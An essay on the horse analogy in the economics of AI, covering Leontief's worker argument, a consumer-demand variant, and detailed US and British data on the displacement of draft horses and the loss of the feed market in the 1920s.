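# The Horse Analogy in the Economics of AI: What Happens When a Group That Consumes No Longer Earns

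## What the horse comparison says about workers and consumers

The horse analogy in economics compares people whose work can be done by machines to the draft horses that pulled ploughs, wagons and machines until tractors, cars and trucks replaced them in the first half of the twentieth century. Economists use it mostly to think about technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply. Commentators have lately also used it to suggest that the economy might do without the spending of people who no longer earn, since horses ate a good part of what farms grew and the economy still grew after they had gone.

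The comparison goes back to Wassily Leontief (1906–1999), who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, a method built on tables of what each industry buys from every other. During the Second World War, he helped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics build a set of these tables for planning the return to a peacetime economy, as Landefeld and McCulla recount in a tribute. He was writing about machines and jobs as early as September 1952, when the contents page of *Scientific American* (1952) listed an essay of his under the question of whether automatic control would cause widespread technological unemployment.

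It is less clear when Leontief first made the horse comparison. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dates it to 1966, but the only text by Leontief that it cites is from 1982. The 1966 date may come from his first volume of collected essays, which was published that year according to his foreword to the second volume of *Essays in Economics*, but this is a guess. Dates given for Leontief's remarks tend to vary. *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) dates a gloomy remark of his about labour to 1952, while their later paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), traces it to a newspaper interview of February 1983. Unless a passage from 1966 turns up, 1979 is the safer starting point for the horse comparison.

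### Leontief's horses, 1979 to 1983

*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) is a short article for the magazine *Challenge*, based on testimony Leontief had given to Congress. It uses horses to illustrate a puzzle about the usual measure of labour productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers or hours worked. Leontief applied this measure to horses on farms that were switching to tractors while their harvests stayed the same, and found that the horses' "productivity" rose steadily as farmers got rid of them.

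Output per horse rises as a farm replaces its horses. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 bushels a year with ten horses, or 100 bushels per horse. The farmer buys a tractor and sells eight horses. If the harvest stays the same, output per horse is now 500 bushels. After one more sale it is 1,000, and by this measure the last horse is the most productive the farm has ever had, though the farmer soon sells it too. Leontief made the same point about long-distance telephone calls. Several thousand operators had once handled a million calls, and a few dozen now sufficed. Once only one operator was left, output per operator would "become infinite on the day that operator is discharged".

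Rising output per worker does not show whether workers are safe or in danger. Output per horse rose even though horses were not safe. But output per worker also rises when a machine helps people do more and employers want more of them, which Leontief thought had happened for most of the previous two centuries.

In 1979 he worried that the American manufacturing week had stopped shrinking in the mid-1940s. It had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 by then, which spread the saving in labour over everybody as leisure. He wanted governments to shorten the week again and top up incomes, and he thought voters could insist on this because "human beings are not horses".

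Leontief gave the fullest version in a *Scientific American* essay of September 1982, which the economist Timothy Taylor quotes at length on his blog, Conversable Economist. Adam and Eve lived well in Paradise without working, Leontief wrote, but if technology took us back there, nobody would earn a wage, and without new income policies everyone would starve. He contrasted this with a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 machines did most of the work, and the family's wage income, properly calculated, might even have fallen, but the family owned the machines and lived much better. Taylor reasonably objects that a farm that stayed in business is an unrepresentative example, since about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime.

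The sentence people usually quote comes from Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), a volume on a National Academy of Engineering symposium; the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter. Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He concluded that "the role of humans as the most important factor of production" would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming "was first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors". Lower wages would delay this, much as smaller oat rations could have delayed the tractor, but tractors could go on improving without limit, while "reductions in feed rations or wages have definite limits".

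### The worker argument

This is the worker argument: people, like horses, can become too costly to employ at any wage they could live on. Leontief never set it out in steps. It seems to need these:

1. An employer keeps a worker only while the worker's marginal product, the extra output gained by adding that one worker, is worth at least what the worker costs.
2. That cost cannot stay below upkeep, which is what it takes to keep a worker or an animal alive and able to work. For people, upkeep is the subsistence wage.
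3. Machines have no such floor. They keep getting cheaper and better until the marginal product of workers in existing jobs is worth less than upkeep.
4. No new work appears in which the displaced workers' marginal product is worth more than upkeep.
5. Therefore employers stop hiring these workers at any wage they could live on.

The LessWrong essay compares a horse's marginal product with its upkeep in a worked example. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has three acres to plough and sells any spare hauling. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30, so the horse's marginal product is 10 ton-miles a day. At ten cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in a dollar a day. If its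 feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer does better without it.

The horse in this example has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. Economists often cite comparative advantage as the reason people will always have something to do. The horse also had something to do, but the work did not earn enough to pay for its oats.

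Critics of the worker argument have mostly called it the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work machines take is lost to people. The LessWrong essay uses canals as its example. A horse towing a boat could move about fifty times what it could pull in a cart, and some observers in eighteenth-century England expected the country to need far fewer horses. But cheap transport brought much more freight, and the country's demand for horses held steady or grew.

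Mabry and Sharplin (1986) made this argument soon after Leontief's chapter appeared, in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that human wants are unlimited, so technology cannot cause lasting involuntary unemployment in a free economy, and any long-run fall in work would be leisure that people had chosen. But unlimited wants guarantee only demand for products, not demand for human labor to make them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not help horses. They add that around 1900, after decades in which railways spread and horse numbers rose, someone could have dismissed worries about horses' work as a "lump of equine labor fallacy" and would soon have been wrong. An article published by the World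 Economic Forum (2015) makes the same joke at greater length, repeating the standard reassurance about wages but replacing wages with oats, apples and grooming.

Acemoglu and Restrepo offer the more serious reply, which disputes premise 4, the claim that no new work appears. In their 2018 paper, technology automates old tasks but also creates new, more complex ones, in which people have a comparative advantage that horses lacked. They estimate that about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs the United States added between 1980 and 2015 are associated with the faster growth of occupations that had many new job titles. This association is large, but it doesn't establish that new tasks caused the job growth. In their model, if capital is cheap enough relative to wages, nobody has much reason to invent new tasks for people, and the economy ends in full automation, which they call Leontief's "horse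 equilibrium". The model also assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks. If machines were as good at the new tasks as at the old ones, the reply would be much weaker.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht uses Leontief's own method to set a much stricter condition for the worker argument. He takes "humans become horses" to mean that no human labour goes into anything anyone finally buys, so a cup of coffee would involve no barista, roaster, trucker or farmer. That would certainly end employment, but the worker argument can come true well before then, because it requires only that most people's work be worth less than their upkeep.

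Leontief had written of a chronic rise in unemployment from one business cycle to the next, and the figures at the time seemed to support him. The US rate stood above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, and Time's *The New Economy* put Michigan's at 14.9%. His reputation suffered when the US rate then fell. Taylor counts several later periods, beginning in the late 1980s, with rates of 5.5% or lower. He thinks new technology did its damage through unequal wages instead. By 2016 the question of whether machines cause lasting unemployment was taken seriously again, at least in newspapers. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, reopened it in *The New York Times* with Leontief's horses in the first line.

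The failed forecast counts against any version of the argument that sets a date. Leontief did allow for delay, though. In the 1983 chapter he expected displaced work to move into services, hiding the loss until services made up "60, 70, or even 90%" of output. That could take a very long time, and a forecast that allows so much delay is hard to disprove, which is a weakness. Still, four decades of low unemployment are evidence about machines that could do some human tasks, while horses were replaced by a machine that, after years of improvement, could do nearly all of their work.

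### The consumer argument

The consumer argument starts from the same history and draws a conclusion about demand: total output can keep growing after a large consuming group stops earning. In steps it goes roughly like this:

1. Draft horses consumed a large share of farm output until machines took over their work.
2. Total output kept growing after most of them had gone.
3. Most human consumers pay with wages, so people who lose their work for good would largely drop out as consumers too.
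4. Other buyers, such as the owners of machines, firms and governments, would take up the output, or the resources behind it, that these people used to take.
5. Therefore total output can keep growing without them.

Premise 3 is the least controversial. An essay in the magazine Commonweal responding to Porter's column describes an important premise of the present economic system: most consumers are also workers, and they buy what they consume with their pay. Its writer drew the opposite conclusion from this premise and asked where consumers' income would come from once there were too few jobs.

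The horse comparison stops being useful at premise 4 because national accounts treat feed for working horses differently from food for people. A farmer who buys oats for a plough team is buying an intermediate input, a good bought to produce something else. A family that buys the same oats for breakfast adds to final demand, which is spending on goods for their own sake or to add to capital (household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports). Oats for a pony kept for fun are also final demand. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of total output, counts only final purchases, because the price of the grain already includes the cost of the plough team's oats.

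A draft horse consumed a great deal, but the customer was the farmer, who bought feed only to get the ploughing done. When a tractor did the work for less, the farmer had money left for other things. When a family loses its wages, shops lose a buyer, and no one else will automatically want to make up the lost spending. Someone may well do so, such as the owner who now keeps the money once paid in wages, but we can't learn that from the history of horses.

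Perhaps this is why the consumer argument has no standard text. In its horse form it seems to appear in conversation, blogs and opinion columns, and economists have not worked it out in print as they have the worker argument. Gresham (2026), in *AI won't break the economy because robots don't buy things*, comes close to discussing it when he notes that steam engines and tractors "didn't buy anything" and that output soared regardless. But in his account, new industries also appeared and living standards rose. People kept earning in that history, so it offers little evidence of what happens if they don't.

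Mao gives the clearest statement of the view that "human consumption is not essential to the economy" in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal blog post from July 2025 that doesn't mention horses. He argues that firms could in principle invest, produce and sell to one another forever, as long as investment remained profitable. In the past it always stopped being profitable without human consumers, he says, because consumption made people more productive. Cars, for example, raised output elsewhere by moving people around. If AI systems took over that role, companies could trade mainly among themselves and outgrow the consumer market.

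On this account, a worker's shopping is like a horse's feed, though Mao may not have had the horse analogy in mind. The accounting complicates his argument. He notes that purchases for AI now count as business investment or intermediate goods, and only investment is part of final demand. His economy would therefore have to keep adding capital indefinitely, with less and less of that capital's output going to households. He describes this as a dystopia to be avoided. The writer Rushkoff attributes a similar vision to AI billionaires in *When AIs become consumers*, but this is a critic's account of their views.

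Among established economists, Brynjolfsson and McAfee come closest when they write that technology could let consumption grow without large-scale human employment, as it once did without large-scale employment of horses. But the consumers in their scenario are still people, who would need an income from somewhere. Others worry about the reverse of the consumer argument. The economist Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks what happens when no one can afford what robots produce. Leontief seems to have leaned toward this view. According to the subtitle of his 1982 essay, which an editor may have written, when machines displace workers "the economy can suffer from a loss of their purchasing power".

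## How many horses were displaced, and how fast

Both arguments assume that horses were displaced quickly, but the figures people quote vary considerably. Writers usually put the US horse population at 21 million in 1900, anywhere from 20 to 27 million at its peak between 1915 and 1920, and about 3 million in 1960. Most of the disagreement arises because some counts leave out mules, city animals, or both.

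The longest series comes from the federal census, which counted animals on farms. The table gives figures in millions. Those up to 1920 come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), and the later ones from its *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. The off-farm animals worked mainly in cities and mines.

| Year | Farm horses | Farm mules | Farm total | Off farms (both) |
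|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | – | – | 4.3 | – |
| 1850 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.9 | – |
| 1860 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 7.4 | – |
| 1870 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 8.3 | – |
| 1880 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 12.2 | – |
| 1890 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 17.5 | – |
| 1900 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 1910 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 24.0 | 3.5 |
| 1920 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| 1925 | 16.4 | 5.7 | 22.1 | – |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 18.9 | – |
| 1935 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 16.7 | – |
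| 1940 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 13.9 | – |
| 1959 | – | – | 3.0 | – |

The figure of 21 million is especially confusing because three different counts come close to it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figure of more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 covers only those on farms, leaving out about 3 million elsewhere. A yearbook entry that a blog reposted as *1938* (2013) gives 21.4 million for 1915, counting farm horses but not mules. In the 1920s, Time reported about 21.5 million for 1920, counting horses on and off farms but again not mules. Brynjolfsson and McAfee may also have mixed two counts. They say the population grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900 and then fell by nearly 88% by 1960, and both figures fit a 1900 total of 24.6 million, on and off farms, better than 21 million.

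The peak also depends on which animals are counted. Farm horses alone numbered just under 20 million in the 1910 and 1920 censuses. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), an economic history of the tractor on American farms, puts the peak for farm horses and mules together at 26.7 million in 1918. Including off-farm animals, the total was already 27.5 million in 1910. It may have come close to 29 million around 1918, but that figure is rough because it adds an annual estimate to a census count. The 3 million at the end of the series covers horses, mules and ponies on farms.

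The combined number of horses and mules on farms is the most useful series here because it covers the whole period. It fell by 89% between 1918 and 1959. About half the animals had gone by 1940, and the decline then sped up, from roughly 3% a year in the 1920s and 1930s to nearly 8% a year between 1940 and 1959. This four-decade decline was slower than the sudden replacement that the AI researcher Andy Jones has described. Counts of horses alone make the early decline look faster, since the number of farm horses fell by 17% between 1920 and 1925 while the number of mules, which did much of the work in the South, increased a little.

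The figures usually quoted for Britain come from the economic historian Gregory Clark. In a passage from *A Farewell to Alms* that The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces, he gives 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The agricultural census counted only 1.5 million horses in Great Britain in 1901, of which 1.1 million did farm work, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*. More than half of Clark's 1901 horses must therefore have worked away from farms. Haulage and commercial passenger transport account for another 1.2 million, according to estimates in *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), an essay on Victorian transport. That leaves over half a million for private carriages, pits, canals and the army, which is plausible. Clark writes of England,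 but his total makes better sense for Great Britain.

### Why numbers grew in the age of steam

Through most of the nineteenth century, the number of horses grew as transport improved, as it had when canals made freight cheaper. Railways fit this pattern less obviously, because they took over long-distance work outright. *A horse-drawn society?* reports that 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did three years later. Doncaster, a staging town on the road north, had 258 coaching and posting horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years with a railway.

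But rail passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and horses carried them. The coach owner George Sherman predicted in 1839 that London's omnibuses and cabs would soon employ as many horses as ever. This proved too cautious, as Britain's commercial passenger horses increased from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901. Its freight horses increased from 161,000 to 702,000 over the same years and reached 832,000 in 1911. Prices also rose. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid almost £55 for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier.

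The locomotive was a substitute for the horse on long routes and a complement on short ones, where it made horses more useful. For seventy years the second effect was larger. The historian Ann Norton Greene, quoted in The Victorian Web, calls this a "symbiosis between steam and horses". The dependence on horses was clear in the autumn of 1872, when horse flu spread through the northeastern United States. Streetcars stopped, goods went undelivered, and saloons ran out of beer, according to Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*. In 1930, one British railway company still had 5,000 horses alongside its 7,000 steam locomotives, according to the historian David Edgerton (2008).

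Short-haul work explains less of the American growth, because about seven in eight American horses and mules were on farms in 1900. Their numbers grew with harvested cropland, which kept expanding until 1920, as Olmstead and Rhode note. Mechanization also raised the demand for horses as long as the machines had no engines, because farmers had more equipment for a team to pull, from planters to reapers.

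The counts gave little warning of the decline. *More Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1910s, reported with surprise that horse prices were still rising despite the car and the delivery truck, and that the country had 3.4% more horses and mules than at the 1910 census.

### One job after another

Street railways were the first large employer of horses to give them up. By 1902, electric trams ran on 97% of American streetcar track, according to Microsoft, though New York's last horse trolley ran until 1917. Trams needed rails and wires, so horses still did delivery rounds, cab work and carting until cars and motor trucks became good enough to replace them. As that happened, the number of horses outside farms fell from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920, while the census found almost no change in the number on farms. New York's fire department retired its last team in December 1922.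 How quickly the remaining city horses disappeared is uncertain. Olmstead and Rhode cite a USDA economist's estimate of 380,000 off-farm horses in 1925, but Time still allowed for 1.8 million in cities at about that date.

Farms took longer to replace horses because a farm horse did many jobs and the early machines could do only a few. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that steam traction engines weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and occasionally exploded. The first commercial gasoline tractors, sold from 1902, were nearly as heavy. Ford's small Fordson of 1917 was far lighter and cost $395 after a price cut in 1922. It ploughed well and could drive a mower or a reaper, but tractors of this type were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton.

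Ploughing took about 60% of the power used in a year to grow wheat, White reports, so farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A tractor that could only plough made those extra horses redundant, but farmers still needed the rest of the team for cultivating and hauling.

Over the next fifteen years manufacturers designed tractors for the remaining jobs. After 1922, International Harvester sold tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that let the engine drive the implement behind it. Its Farmall stood high off the ground on small front wheels and could work among growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode date it to 1924, while White puts trials in 1923 and wide release in 1925. General-purpose tractors of this kind made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields, and within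 six years 95% of new American tractors had them. From 1934 there was also a small model for farms that had only ever owned one horse or mule.

Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. That was about forty years after the first commercial gasoline tractor.

### Tractors and horses on the same farm

Many farmers bought a tractor long before they gave up their horses. Olmstead and Rhode's ownership figures for 1940 show that tractors alone were still rare:

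| Share of US farms with | 1940 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| Both | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 24.7% |

Many of the farms with neither probably paid a contractor or a neighbour to do their tractor work.

Ownership figures understate the shift from horses to tractors, because bigger farms generally bought tractors first and one tractor could pull as much as several horses. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40% in 1930 and 65% in 1940. New purchases shifted earlier. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the power farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Total pulling power also rose far beyond what animals had ever supplied, growing more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960 on roughly the same cropland.

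Many farms kept both horses and tractors, partly because most tractors could not do all the farm work until the late 1930s. Olmstead and Rhode's other reason is that horses became cheap. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Feed prices had fallen too, so a farmer with a team had less reason to replace it.

Horse prices fell even where there were hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. The South's horses lost most of their market value well before tractors replaced them, and the low prices helped to delay the switch to tractors.

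### What became of the surplus animals

Relatively few of the displaced American horses went straight to slaughter. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government study that found 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6%. The share rose after the war but stayed below half. These figures exclude uninspected plants and animals that farmers killed themselves, so the true share must have been somewhat higher. Still, many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and Olmstead and Rhode think this was partly because they were attached to the animals.

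Displacement seems to have been harsher in Britain. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* quotes a 1952 report by the Blue Cross, an animal charity, which counted 719,500 farm horses slaughtered since 1939. The charity also estimated that Britain had lost 1.5 million horses in 14 years, which would mean slaughter accounted for about half of the fall. But the 1.5 million estimate looks high next to the 0.9 million horses in the official farm returns for 1931.

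In the United States, most of the early decline came from a fall in breeding. Olmstead and Rhode explain this using the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of rearing a colt. They are tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another one. Breeding is profitable only when the ratio is above one. The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. In their regressions, a lasting 10% drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%.

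In 1910, according to the census, farms had 1.73 million horse colts from the previous year's foaling. That number fell to 1.20 million in 1920 and 0.49 million in 1930. Breeders were also leaving the business. According to USDA's 1925 bulletin, the number of registered stallions in 22 states fell by 16% in 1922 alone. In its 1931 yearbook, the department warned that breeders were producing only half of the million horse colts needed each year to keep numbers steady. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

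By a rough calculation, fewer births and ordinary losses (which include horses sold for meat at the end of their working lives) can account for nearly all of the decline in the 1920s. If it took a million colts a year to maintain some 13.5 million farm horses, about 7.4% of them died or wore out each year. Farms had around 16.5 million horses on average during the 1920s, so at that rate they would have lost about 12 million over the decade. Judging by the colt counts, about 6 million were born. The net loss would then be about 6 million, close to the actual fall of 6.3 million between the 1920 and 1930 censuses. Fewer births and ordinary losses are less likely to explain nearly all of the decline after 1940, when numbers fell more than twice as fast and slaughter became more common.

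### Reading a horse count as an employment figure

The number of horses is only loosely related to the number of horses in work, though people who use the horse analogy often treat them as the same. The population includes colts too young to work. Animals aged three and over peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, five years after the population as a whole, because breeders cut back on colts before farmers cut back on working horses. The population also includes old horses that did little work. If a farmer bought a Fordson tractor and kept his four horses but worked them half as many days, the count stayed the same, so it misses the first stage of displacement. The count can even rise when there is no work for horses. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them for recreation, and there were more on farms than in 1960.

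The number of horses was also a late sign of displacement. By 1925 the real price of a horse had fallen by more than half in a decade and most new farm power came from tractors, but farms still had 22 million horses and mules, only about a sixth below the peak. For people, the closest equivalents to those earlier signs would be pay and hiring.

The biggest difference between horses and people is that horse numbers could follow demand. Breeders raised horses to sell and stopped when it no longer paid. People mostly don't have children to sell their labour at a profit, so if demand for human work collapsed, the population would stay about the same, and the loss would appear as lower wages, shorter hours or unemployment. The 89% fall in farm horses and mules is good evidence that nearly all the demand for their work disappeared within four decades. It is not an 89% unemployment rate, and it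 is little guide to how a large population fares once nobody wants its work, because many of the horses that tractors made unnecessary were never born.

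## What the loss of the horse feed market did to the economy

As the number of horses fell, so did demand for feed, which had been a large part of American farming. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules consumed the output of about 22% of all harvested cropland, and animals in cities and mines consumed another 5%. The combined area peaked at 93 million acres in 1915. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture.

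The US Department of Agriculture put a working horse's yearly ration at 70 bushels of oats, 15 to 20 bushels of corn, 1 to 1.5 tons of hay and an acre of pasture. The grain weighed a little over a ton and a half. Growing the grain and hay took about three acres of cropland at the yields of the time.

Popular accounts often give a figure of five acres per horse. Hayward Econ Blog's *The Demise of the Horse and Mule Era* (2013) multiplies five acres by the 22.4 million animals lost between 1915 and 1960 and gets 112 million acres, which is more cropland than horses were using before the decline. Another blog, The Unbroken Window, puts the figure at five acres per horse for oats alone. Five acres may be about right for a city horse, though. Olmstead and Rhode's figures attribute 14 million acres in 1915 to a little under 3 million off-farm animals, and city horses generally got more feed than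 farm horses.

Most of this feed never reached a market. Farmers sold only 26% of the oat crop in the census years 1909 and 1919. They kept about a tenth for seed and fed the rest to their own animals. Farm horses and mules ate around 44% of the country's oats and about a fifth of its corn. City stables and mines had to buy all their feed. It took 14 million acres to grow, or 15% of the total, so farmers sold at least that share of horse feed. The true share was higher because some farmers bought feed from others, but it is hard to say by how much.

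When a brewery replaced its wagon teams with trucks, the farmer who had sold it feed lost a customer. A farmer who replaced his own team with a tractor could use the land that had fed his horses to grow crops for sale, which competed with his neighbours' crops. Both changes pushed farm prices down, the first by reducing demand and the second by adding to supply.

### What farmers did with the land

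The feed market for city horses almost disappeared. Between 1915 and 1930, the cropland that fed off-farm animals fell from 14 million acres to 2 million, while the cropland for farm animals fell from 79 million to 63 million. Off-farm animals had used only 15% of the land but accounted for more than two-fifths of the decline.

Estimates from the time are lower than this total of 28 million acres. Nourse (1929), in *Agriculture*, a chapter of a survey for a presidential committee, put the lost demand at no less than 15 to 18 million acres of hay and grain. A government report of about 1930, partly reproduced in Hayward Econ Blog's *the story of 7 million missing horses* (2013), gave 18.5 million acres for the 1920s alone. One reason for low estimates is that the remaining horses were also eating less, because farmers with a car or a tractor worked them less and cut their rations. On New York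 farms that kept accounts, grain per horse fell by about a fifth between 1914–18 and 1922–26. If we allow for similar cuts as well as for missing animals, the land released between 1918 and 1929 also comes to about 28 million acres.

The inflation-adjusted price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930, and by the late 1920s oats and corn were cheap as well. Many Corn Belt farmers still didn't cut back on feed crops. Nourse explains that oats and hay had a fixed place in the usual crop rotation, and farmers had bought equipment and learned skills suited to it. Nobody had yet found a replacement that worked as well as the old sequence of corn, oats and meadow.

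Farmers who did switch often moved the surplus into another market. In California, land under hay fell from 2.3 million acres in 1920 to 1.8 million in 1928, while land under bearing fruit trees and vines rose from 1.0 million to 1.7 million. Not all of this was due to the decline in horses, but Nourse thought former grain and hay fields were turning into orchards and vineyards fast enough to oversupply parts of the fruit business. Some of the corn that horses no longer ate went to hogs, which helped keep pork exports slightly above their pre-war level. Much of the spare pasture eventually went to dairy cows and beef cattle, but this took time. The number of cattle in the country rose only from 61.8 million in 1910 to 65.1 million in 1933.

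By 1960, horses and mules needed 5 million acres of cropland, 88 million fewer than in 1915. The released land equalled about two-thirds of all the cropland harvested in 1920 in the territory of the Louisiana Purchase. Econlib quotes a biography of the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, which claims that the tractor released 75 million acres, enough to feed 45 million people, and "doubled production of the nation's basic staple". The land could plausibly have fed 45 million people at later yields, but doubling production is implausible from the extra land alone. If horses used 27% of the cropland, giving all of it to other crops would have increased the land under those crops by 37%.

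### The Census Bureau's claim of 1933

Microsoft president Brad Smith argues in an essay for the company that falling demand for horse feed helped cause the farm depression of the 1920s, and that weak farms then held back the whole economy during the Great Depression of the 1930s. As evidence, he quotes the Census Bureau, which in 1933 called the change from horses to cars "one of the main contributing factors of the present economic situation".

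Smith took the quotation from *Horses at Work*, a history by Ann Norton Greene. The original source is probably *The Farm Horse*, an 84-page report on the 1930 farm census, which a library catalogue lists as Pettet's *Horses. 15th census of United States* (1933). The date and the subject both fit. According to the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* page, the report examined the causes and effects of the decline in work animals. This is broader than the switch from horses to cars because it includes tractors.

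A statistical agency's opinion deserves some weight, but this one was written at the bottom of the Depression, when every farm problem looked like a cause, and the agency was describing only one cause among several. Smith goes further and suggests that the absence of horses on Broadway contributed to the fall of stock prices on Wall Street. The timing makes this unlikely, because most city horses had gone by 1925 and stock prices kept rising until 1929. Smith is also careless with numbers, claiming that the United States was making 20 million cars a year by 1923, more than the country then had on its roads.

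Horse breeders, who wanted to sell more horses, made the same case. According to *The Horse Again*, a 1934 newspaper report, members of the Horse Association of America blamed the farm crisis partly on the loss of horses and the 40 million acres that had fed them. They counted about nine million missing animals, which works out to more than four acres each. *Popularity of Horses*, a 1933 item in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, repeated an estimate that every 300,000 horses displaced cost farmers £12 million in produce. This is £40 a horse, while the horses in a sale described in the same item fetched an average of £14.

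But people who weren't selling horses also thought the lost feed market mattered. Nourse, who later became the first chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, called the resulting disruption of prices "severe". Olmstead and Rhode, writing seventy years later, think the land released from growing feed "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices" and added to the pressure for government farm programmes. The disagreement is about how much of the slump the lost market explains.

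### Horses and the farm crash

The timing of the price falls is a fairly good test. The table compares the Department of Agriculture's counts of farm horses and mules with its index of farm prices, which Nourse reprints. The last column shows the prices farmers received relative to the prices they paid. A figure below 100 means a given quantity of farm produce bought less than in 1910–14.

| Year | Farm horses and mules (millions) | Prices farmers received (1910–14 = 100) | Prices received relative to prices paid |
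|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 26.5 | 209 | 102 |
| 1920 | 25.3 | 205 | 99 |
| 1921 | 24.7 | 116 | 75 |
| 1923 | 23.6 | 135 | 88 |
| 1925 | 22.2 | 147 | 92 |
| 1926 | 21.5 | 136 | 87 |

Between 1920 and 1921, farm prices fell by 43% and the number of farm horses and mules fell by about 2%. City horses were disappearing faster, but the loss of one year's feed demand still could not have caused a crash this large. By 1925, farm prices had partly recovered, while the number of horses continued to fall.

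The end of the war explains the crash much better. European demand for American food fell, and prices fell throughout the economy. Even the goods farmers bought became about a quarter cheaper in 1921. Debt made the fall in prices far more damaging. Farm mortgage debt had more than doubled during the 1910s, and many farmers had borrowed to buy land at wartime prices. A farmer who took out a loan in 1920 had to sell about three-quarters more produce in 1921 to make the same payment. Taxes on farm property kept rising, and by 1925 they were two and a half times their 1914 level.

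Rural banks had made many of these loans. More than 5,000 American banks closed between 1921 and 1929, most of them small and rural. Low oat and hay prices must have pushed some borrowers into default, but the bad loans dated mainly from the wartime land boom, and most of those borrowers would have struggled to repay anyway.

The loss of horses looks more important in the years after the crash, when farm prices stayed low. American exports of the five main cereals fell from 533 million bushels in 1921–22 to 210 million in 1925–26, a drop of roughly nine million tons, as Canada, Argentina and Australia sold more. Nourse's 15 to 18 million acres would have fed five or six million horses, which would have eaten eight to ten million tons of grain a year at the Department of Agriculture's ration. So the lost feed market was about as big as the lost export market. This comparison slightly overstates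 the importance of losing the horses, because exports in 1921–22 were unusually high and in 1925–26 were still above their level just before the war.

Other changes pushed in the same direction. Americans were eating more lightly and wearing less cotton and wool. Farmers in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas had ploughed up millions of acres of grazing land since 1920 to grow cotton and wheat, and better methods let each farmer produce more. Nourse lists these causes alongside the decline of the horse without trying to weigh them against one another.

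What happened after 1930 also counts against treating the horse as a main cause. Tractors and motor vehicles released about 28 million acres in the fifteen years to 1930 and another 60 million in the next thirty, which is close to two million acres a year in both periods. Yet American farmers prospered in the 1940s, when the armed forces and the Allies wanted all the food they could get. By the 1950s they had surpluses again, though government price supports protected many farmers. Released land hurt farmers much less when other demand for their crops was strong.

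### What the lost feed was worth

This rough estimate of the lost feed sales uses round farm prices for the late 1920s of 40 cents a bushel for oats, 80 cents a bushel for corn and $12 a ton for hay. At those prices, a horse that ate 70 bushels of oats, 17.5 bushels of corn and 1.25 tons of hay a year cost $57 to feed, or $19 for each of its three acres. The table applies the $19 an acre to the land released between 1915 and 1930 and compares the result with round late-1920s figures for farmers' cash receipts ($11 billion), their net income ($6 billion) and national income ($80 billion).

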